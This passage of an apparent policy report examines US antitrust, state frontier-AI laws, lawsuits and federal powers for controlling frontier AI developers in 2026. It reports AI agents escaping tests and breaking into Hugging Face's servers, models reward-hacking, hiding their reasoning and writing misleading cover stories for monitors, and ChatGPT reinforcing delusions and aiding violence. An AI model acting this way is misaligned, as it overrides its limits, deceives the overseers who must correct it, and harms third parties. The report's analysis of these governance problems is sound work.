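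The administration also sees less need for a pause. Amodei was worried about the race between AI laboratories, but in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, called it a "blessing" that at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, though it apparently did not survive later negotiations.

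### Would a joint pause be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat the most harmful kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Under that rule, companies can usually share information about a dangerous jailbreak or write a common safety test. An agreement to stop training larger models for six months would be much riskier, because its purpose is to hold products back.

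Safety reasons might not protect an agreement between AI companies to pause development from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a pause might prevent a disaster that would destroy the market, but they would still be arguing that competition is dangerous.

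The government has also sued companies for slowing a technology down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers' agreement had kept a protective technology out of cars, so it was worse for the public than an AI pause would be if Amodei is right about the danger. Fifty years later, Trump's first administration investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to make cleaner cars than federal rules required. It closed the case after a few months without taking action, but the investigation showed that even an agreement meant to benefit the public can draw antitrust scrutiny.

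Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

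The plaintiffs will probably have trouble proving an agreement. Endorsing an essay on social media doesn't commit a company to any particular pace, and companies are free to jointly ask the government for regulation. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case get three times their losses, so even a weak case is a threat when there are millions of subscribers. The companies' lawyers are likely to advise against anything more definite than an essay.

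### The options short of a new exemption

Competition lawyers disagree about how much cooperation this risk prevents. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests. Both could be right, since a company may avoid lawful cooperation because it is unsure what the law allows.

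For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many answered, so this is more a collection of opinions than a survey. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One doubted that today's agencies would handle the job well. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, a friendlier response than calling them "moat-digging".

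A review letter would not give Amodei everything he needs, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, who could still sue. A 1984 law on joint research limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses if companies notify the government of a research venture in advance. The law could help with a shared testing laboratory, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, which a pause would do.

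Trump may already have a stronger tool in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. Unlike the act's power to demand reports, Section 708 has no expiry date. Officials would have to argue that slowing AI down serves national defense, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would work. Using the law this way would be ambitious, but the main obstacle is that Trump doesn't want a slowdown.

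### Why the law can block a pause without requiring caution

The Sherman Act restricts agreements between companies but almost nothing that a company does on its own, and it does not distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. Anthropic, for example, can lawfully stop training new models tomorrow or train them twice as fast.

That is a problem for a company that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers and staff to rivals, and the most advanced AI will still progress at nearly the same speed. In July 2026, senior employees at several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They proposed that governments support a coordinated slowdown. Without that support, companies that coordinate one may violate the Sherman Act.

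The subscribers' lawyers argue that competition makes companies more responsible, because each has to answer for its own product. Competition can have this effect when customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one and would suffer the harm themselves. The effect is much weaker when the product endangers people who aren't customers, or when nobody can tell it is dangerous until the harm is done.

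The antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress ordered every developer to slow down, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But the administration opposes both an antitrust exemption and strong regulation, which rules out the two most obvious ways to slow the whole industry. Trump's criminal power also looks odd here, because executives might risk breaking a criminal law, the Sherman Act, by agreeing to be more careful. Willful violations can bring up to 10 years in prison for individuals and fines of up to $100 million for companies. The Justice Department normally prosecutes only price-fixing and similar schemes, however, and there is no sign that it would charge anyone over a pause.

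### Medicines, cars and toys

Some agencies can keep a dangerous product off the market, but only certain kinds of product. The Food and Drug Administration must clear or approve many medical devices before anyone can sell them, and it has authorized more than 1,000 that use AI. Whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for, so a program for finding tumors in scans is covered, but a general model that a patient asks about a scan usually isn't. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can force a recall of cars with unsafe driving software, and in 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change its Autopilot system. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a chatbot toy if its battery catches fire, but its authority over what the toy tells a child is much less clear. (The Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of that commission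 as well, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).) Each of these agencies can check a finished product against standards for its known purpose. While a company is training a general model, the model has no single purpose, and no patient, driver or child is using it yet. A developer could therefore train a model capable of designing a pathogen without needing permission from any of these agencies.

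## Do state laws and private lawsuits fill the gap?

When Trump wrote that "we" have power over AI companies, he meant the federal government. But the laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws, which a president can't enforce. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under much older laws, and people injured by an AI system can sue its developer for damages. These suits avoid some of the obstacles federal prosecutors face, but most come after the harm. The administration has also spent the past year trying to get rid of some of the state laws.

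### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

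SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping its developer's control.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. This duty is useful because companies can cause harm with models they never release, as OpenAI did in July. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the summaries from the state's public records act, so the public can't read them.

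New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's law and give broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, file disclosures with the state and report incidents, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier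 drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
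| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this kind, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI. The report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

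California's fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer that only just meets the revenue threshold would lose 0.2% of a year's revenue for a violation. Neither state's law lets officials stop a release because a model looks too dangerous. However, the laws make some voluntary federal measures compulsory. California requires a developer to publish a safety framework, whereas joining Trump's testing framework is optional.

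### The attack that didn't count

The first serious test of SB 53 was the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents broke into the company's servers. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It apparently fit none of the law's categories of "critical safety incident". Most of these require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

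State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill required developers to test models extensively before release, build in a way to shut them down, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Wiener's criticism is fair on reporting, although a 72-hour deadline doesn't help if an incident falls outside the definition of what must be reported. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

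The legislature's session ended a week after that report. Two of its late bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a state-recognized framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Such measures could eventually help supply the common audit standard that the White House accord lacked.

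California doesn't appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53 yet. Much still depends on how officials carry out the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect those choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### Nine states sue over ChatGPT

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. Its ten-count complaint also names Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists legal theories including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings,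 according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They rely on state consumer protection laws, which resemble the Federal Trade Commission Act but often let a state seek fines for a first offense. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the core claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The states also allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence.

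OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI has reason to take the suits seriously, since similar consumer protection claims had won $942 million from Meta, according to the same report.

Most of this is about chatbots harming their users, which is very different from the dangers Amodei described. But some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would be a stronger preventive measure than anything the federal government has imposed on AI training. A judge seems unlikely to grant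 it, because judges normally fit an order to the violation, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with how OpenAI trains its next model.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's case is much closer to frontier risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

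The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

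The complaint's title cites two old laws and not SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end something that endangers many people. Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, and he can ask for changes before the next one. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

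OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but it's a weak legal defense because a company can't excuse its own conduct by pointing to similar conduct by others.

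The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to clean up lead paint in homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's case avoids part of that objection because it concerns what OpenAI did on its own computers. He still has to persuade a judge that the danger continues, and a company that has rebuilt its test environment will argue that the danger has ended.

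### What private plaintiffs can do

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, went further in November and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this California law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organization spends responding to a practice can count as such a loss. The groups can therefore argue that they qualify, unlike most people who are merely at risk.

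The more usual route is to sue for a tort, a wrong for which the victim can claim damages. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that a company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their injury. Hugging Face could bring such a claim without proving that OpenAI wanted the agents to break in. The warnings OpenAI's employees received in May and June don't amount to criminal intent, but they would be good evidence of carelessness.

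Under product liability law, a company can be responsible for a defective design or an inadequate warning, and in many states this applies even if the company was careful. Courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but the case later settled.

Tort law has gaps in how it covers the risks from frontier models. If a criminal uses a model to make a weapon and kills people with it, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the deaths. People who lose only money often get nothing. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak in Los Angeles, California's highest court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income without an injury or damage to their property. If an AI agent took down much of the internet for a week, millions of businesses would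 be in the same position.

### When the damage is more than a company can pay

The threat of damages works well to prevent ordinary harms. If a developer expects to pay $10 million for each accident its product causes, it will spend $1 million to prevent one.

Lawsuits are too weak a deterrent against very large harms because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion. A $20 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the shareholders. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be no lawsuit.

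This has happened on a smaller scale. The California utility PG&E had faced the threat of lawsuits for decades, but it still went bankrupt in 2019 with an estimated $30 billion in liability for wildfires. The trust that compensated victims could not pay their claims in full.

Insurance is the usual answer, since insurers have their own money at stake and can demand precautions. But according to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint quotes the company's November filing for its stock offering, which warned about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident".

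### Zephyr Teachout's case for the old laws

Teachout made the best-known argument for relying on these laws in her September 26 essay for The Capitol Forum. She accuses AI companies of asking to be "untethered" from ordinary law through an antitrust exemption, their own regulator and a ban on state AI laws. She argues that they learned this approach from the internet industry, which Congress shielded in 1996 from many lawsuits over what users post. She says immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars to them, and that companies find new regulators easier to control than old ones.

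Like Trump, Teachout says that the law already applies to dangerous AI and that the companies asking for a new system have ulterior motives. But Trump thinks a strong president is enough of a safeguard, while Teachout wants many enforcers so that no company can escape by winning over one of them. She would strengthen private lawsuits and whistleblower laws and add new safety laws, so she doesn't think existing law is sufficient.

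The events of 2026 support her view on enforcement. California sued over the Hugging Face attack, while the Justice Department announced nothing. The Federal Trade Commission now answers to the president, but Bonta could still sue a company that the White House favored.

Her confidence in liability is harder to share. She says it made cars safer, and lawsuits did push carmakers to fix dangerous designs. But people had been suing carmakers for half a century when Congress created federal safety standards in 1966, and those standards put seat belts in every new car. Car deaths are also spread across many crashes, so juries had thousands of cases from which to learn what a safe design looks like. If a disaster causes more damage than a company is worth, the first case may come too late. Having 50 enforcers doesn't help much, because they would all be collecting from the same company.

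She is also too quick to treat a specialist regulator as a favor to industry. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and medicine all have to satisfy one before selling anything. The important question is whether companies also get immunity from other laws in exchange, and she is right to resist that.

In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The attorneys general know their own powers well, so their request is some evidence that those powers aren't enough.

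### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 aimed at removing state AI laws he considers excessive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones". Congress can pass a statute that overrides state law, which is called preemption, but a president can't do this by executive order.

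The order therefore told agencies to oppose the laws in other ways. The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws. Agencies were to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider whether their own rules could override state laws.

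In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) finds problems with nearly all of this. The task force's main theory was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress control. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the farmers were in other states. States generally lose such cases only when they favor their own businesses, and SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. An older test also lets judges strike down laws whose burdens clearly exceed their benefits, but Bullock doubts that a court would second-guess a legislature about safety.

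The federal agencies also have weak grounds for preempting state AI laws. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI isn't a telecommunications service. Bullock cites a staunch supporter of preemption who called the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Federal Trade Commission was to argue that state bans on algorithmic discrimination force AI models to deceive people. But Colorado's law, the main target, covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, so it's hard to see how it forced models to deceive anyone.

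Withholding money may work better. The order targets broadband grants, and more than $21 billion could be at stake. Congress set a formula for distributing the grants and never mentioned AI laws, which helps the states. But Congress also protected grant decisions from most court review, and a state might give in rather than wait years for a ruling. Bullock notes that this pressure would be strongest on poorer, rural and mostly Republican states, while California and New York can afford to ignore it.

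### What the administration has done since

The Justice Department targeted Colorado first. xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the state's discrimination law, and the department joined the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring discrimination based on race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department's complaint left out the interstate commerce theory, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), so its lawyers may have shared Bullock's doubts. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. By mid-July the state had repealed the law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

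In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for the list of onerous laws and still hadn't published it when the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

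The federal government apparently hasn't sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A leaked draft of the December order criticized SB 53 by name, but the version Trump signed didn't mention it. The states' frontier AI laws have survived so far, and the administration's lawyers have opposed laws on discrimination and fake nudes.

Congress hasn't helped Trump much either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later bipartisan draft bill from two House members would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

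### Can existing law be enough if part of it has to go?

The administration responds that the country needs a single set of rules. Developers release the same model in every state, and 50 sets of conflicting rules could cost them a lot without making anyone safer. One state could also set policy for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere didn't elect its legislature. Someone who believes federal powers are sufficient can consistently want the state laws gone, since on that view they add only paperwork.

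This argument would be more persuasive if a federal rulebook existed. No federal law makes a developer publish a safety framework, report a critical incident or assess the risks of models it uses internally. If a court struck down SB 53, those duties would disappear in California, and no federal official could restore them under existing statutes without a legal challenge. The state laws on frontier AI also differ less than the order suggests, because New York amended its act to match California's and both apply only to very large companies.

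The administration has also undercut its own argument. The December order asked Congress for a national standard, but in September Attorney General Todd Blanche said of new AI laws, "We don't need it." A government can replace state laws with a federal one, or leave them in place and say that existing law is enough. But removing them without a replacement would leave less law to police AI companies than there was when Trump said they could already be policed.

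Many of the lawsuits would probably continue even if the administration got its way, because the order and the House draft target laws about AI, while the attorneys general rely mostly on consumer protection and nuisance laws that apply to every business. Republicans hold the attorney general's office in seven of the eight states that sued in October, and in Florida, so Trump would have to oppose officials from his own party to stop those suits.

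## Which dangers do the existing powers miss, and what would new laws add?

State laws and private lawsuits mostly work after harm has occurred. The strongest federal power that works in advance is the export-control letter, which depends on a foreigner having access to the model. The table applies the five questions from the opening section to five dangers, using the strongest federal power available against each.

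| Danger | Strongest federal power | Who can use it | What it covers | Does it work before harm? | What officials must show | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model for cyberattacks or weapons | Export-control letter | Commerce Secretary | Foreigners' access to a model the developer hosts | Yes | Their own finding of a national security risk | Very little |
| AI agents break into systems unprompted | Unfairness case | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Careless containment that injures consumers | Rarely, though an order can help prevent a repeat | Substantial injury, actual or likely | Full |
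| A company keeps a dangerous model for internal use | Export-control letter | Commerce Secretary | Foreign employees' access | Yes, but American staff can carry on | Their own finding of a national security risk | Very little |
| People have already downloaded a dangerous open-weight model | Hacking and weapons laws | Federal prosecutors | People who misuse the model | Only if prosecutors catch an attempt or a plot | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Full |
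| Development outpaces safety work | Allocation of chips under the Defense Production Act, if Congress has renewed it | President | Scarce materials that national defense needs | In theory | Scarcity and a defense need | Uncertain, because no president has tried this |

### Criminals and runaway agents

The government is best prepared for criminals who use a model that its developer still hosts, because Commerce can force the developer to take the model offline within hours. But this works only while the developer can't tell which users are American. Suppose the developer starts checking passports, and someone then finds a jailbreak that makes the model help with growing a pathogen. Commerce could cut off customers in Toronto that evening, but an American man in Ohio would keep his account. Officials could ask the company to fix the model, and it would probably agree, but Commerce's letter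 wouldn't require it to. Prosecutors could charge the man if they knew about him and he had taken a real step toward making a weapon.

Officials were even less able to act before the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can ask a judge to stop an unfair practice that is about to happen, so in principle it could have tried to halt OpenAI's evaluation after agents first got online without permission in May. But OpenAI had no duty to tell the FTC about that access, and it didn't tell the public until August. An FTC order could now help prevent another attack by OpenAI's agents, but it wouldn't bind OpenAI's competitors.

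### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safe to release. The article cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

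Part of the problem comes from how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward without doing what the test was meant to measure, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". If so, researchers are losing one of their main ways of checking a model when they need it more.

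Some of the employees think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. The companies could also keep future frontier models internal and give outsiders only limited access, through products for science, mathematics or business.

The report relies on anonymous sources, and the companies haven't published the test results behind it. An AI company may also benefit from a reputation for having impressive unreleased models. But the companies' replies to Axios were closer to agreement than denial. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also said it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security.

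Anthropic is right that an internal model can still be dangerous. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. A thief could steal an internal model's weights, and the company might give the model access to company code, computers and research. The most worrying use is probably building the next model. If a model that deceives its monitors helps design and train its successor, the company may have a more capable model that it understands even less.

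Suppose tests show that a developer's new model hides its reasoning. The company decides not to sell it and uses 10,000 copies to develop a successor. Commerce could require a license before foreign employees use the model, which might disrupt the project, but the copies would keep running. The FTC could demand documents, but it would struggle to bring a case without a customer, a false claim or an injury. Prosecutors would have no obvious crime to charge. Trump's voluntary framework would help little, because its 30 days of government access come before a release, and this company isn't planning one. The September accord covers monitoring during training but has no penalty for companies that ignore it.

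The SEC might have a slightly larger role if the developer is a public company, as Anthropic now is. It could ask whether investors knew about the risk, but it couldn't stop the work.

Officials could still pressure the company indirectly. It presumably sells other models, and Commerce could threaten to issue an export-control letter covering them. That might work, but the government would be using a rule about foreigners' access to one product to control the private use of another. The threat would also work badly against a laboratory with no products.

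SB 53 requires reports on internal use, so a California official might learn about the 10,000 copies before anyone in the federal government does. But the law doesn't let that official stop the copies.

New laws could make this gap worse if they apply only to releases. A company that needs permission to release a model but not to use it has one more reason to keep it internal. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a release, such as whether a company has released a model if it lets a university submit a math problem and sends back only the proof. The answer would matter a great deal if companies adopt the limited-access plan that some of their employees favor.

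### Models that nobody can recall, and the speed of development

Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, officials can only prosecute those who misuse it and help hospitals and utilities fix the software flaws it can find. Commerce might also be able to bar American companies from using a particular Chinese model, but a criminal would ignore the ban. A law could contain an open-weight model only before its publication, and the United States doesn't control whether foreign developers publish theirs.

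The speed of development is a different kind of problem, because each step may be legal and harmless. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to Mills. So the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed some kind of industry-wide limit. If Trump agreed with them, he would have no clear legal way to impose one. He could try to divert chips under the Defense Production Act, or use it to sponsor a voluntary agreement, but he would have to present a safety policy as a defense policy.

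### What the government can find out

No general federal law requires a developer to report that a model has escaped a test, deceived its monitors or learned to help design a weapon, and officials can't act on a danger they don't know about. Federal rules mostly require companies to be honest in what they do tell the government or investors, and the White House task force's demand for reports of rogue behavior isn't binding. California already requires reports of some serious incidents, and New York will from January 1.

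More than two dozen people told a reporter things about unreleased models that no federal law required their companies to tell the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had already complained in a September 16 letter to the Senate that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for independent evaluations both before companies use models internally and before they release them.

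A separate House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify Congress, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

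Reports are useful only if somebody can check them. Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts this funding at roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition.

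With those resources, CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But a permanent government presence inside the companies would need far more people. Placing five evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take CAISI's entire staff.

This is cheap to improve. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, which Rasser compares to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. An earlier draft bill from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts more than the normal government scale. A commerce secretary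 can now replace CAISI's leaders or change its mission at will. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill from Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

More money wouldn't be enough, because nobody yet knows how to do some of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The same criticism applies to most of the bills in Congress. A model that hides its reasoning could also make test results falsely reassuring. Independent testers with access to internal models would still find out which tests fail, but the government currently has no right to that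 access.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, though the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Like California's law, the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. Organizations licensed by Commerce would assess whether the very largest developers'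 precautions are good enough. Developers that broke those assessment rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The July text would also have fixed the problem that kept the Hugging Face attack from counting as an incident in California, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase seems to fit agents that leave their test and take over another company's server. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

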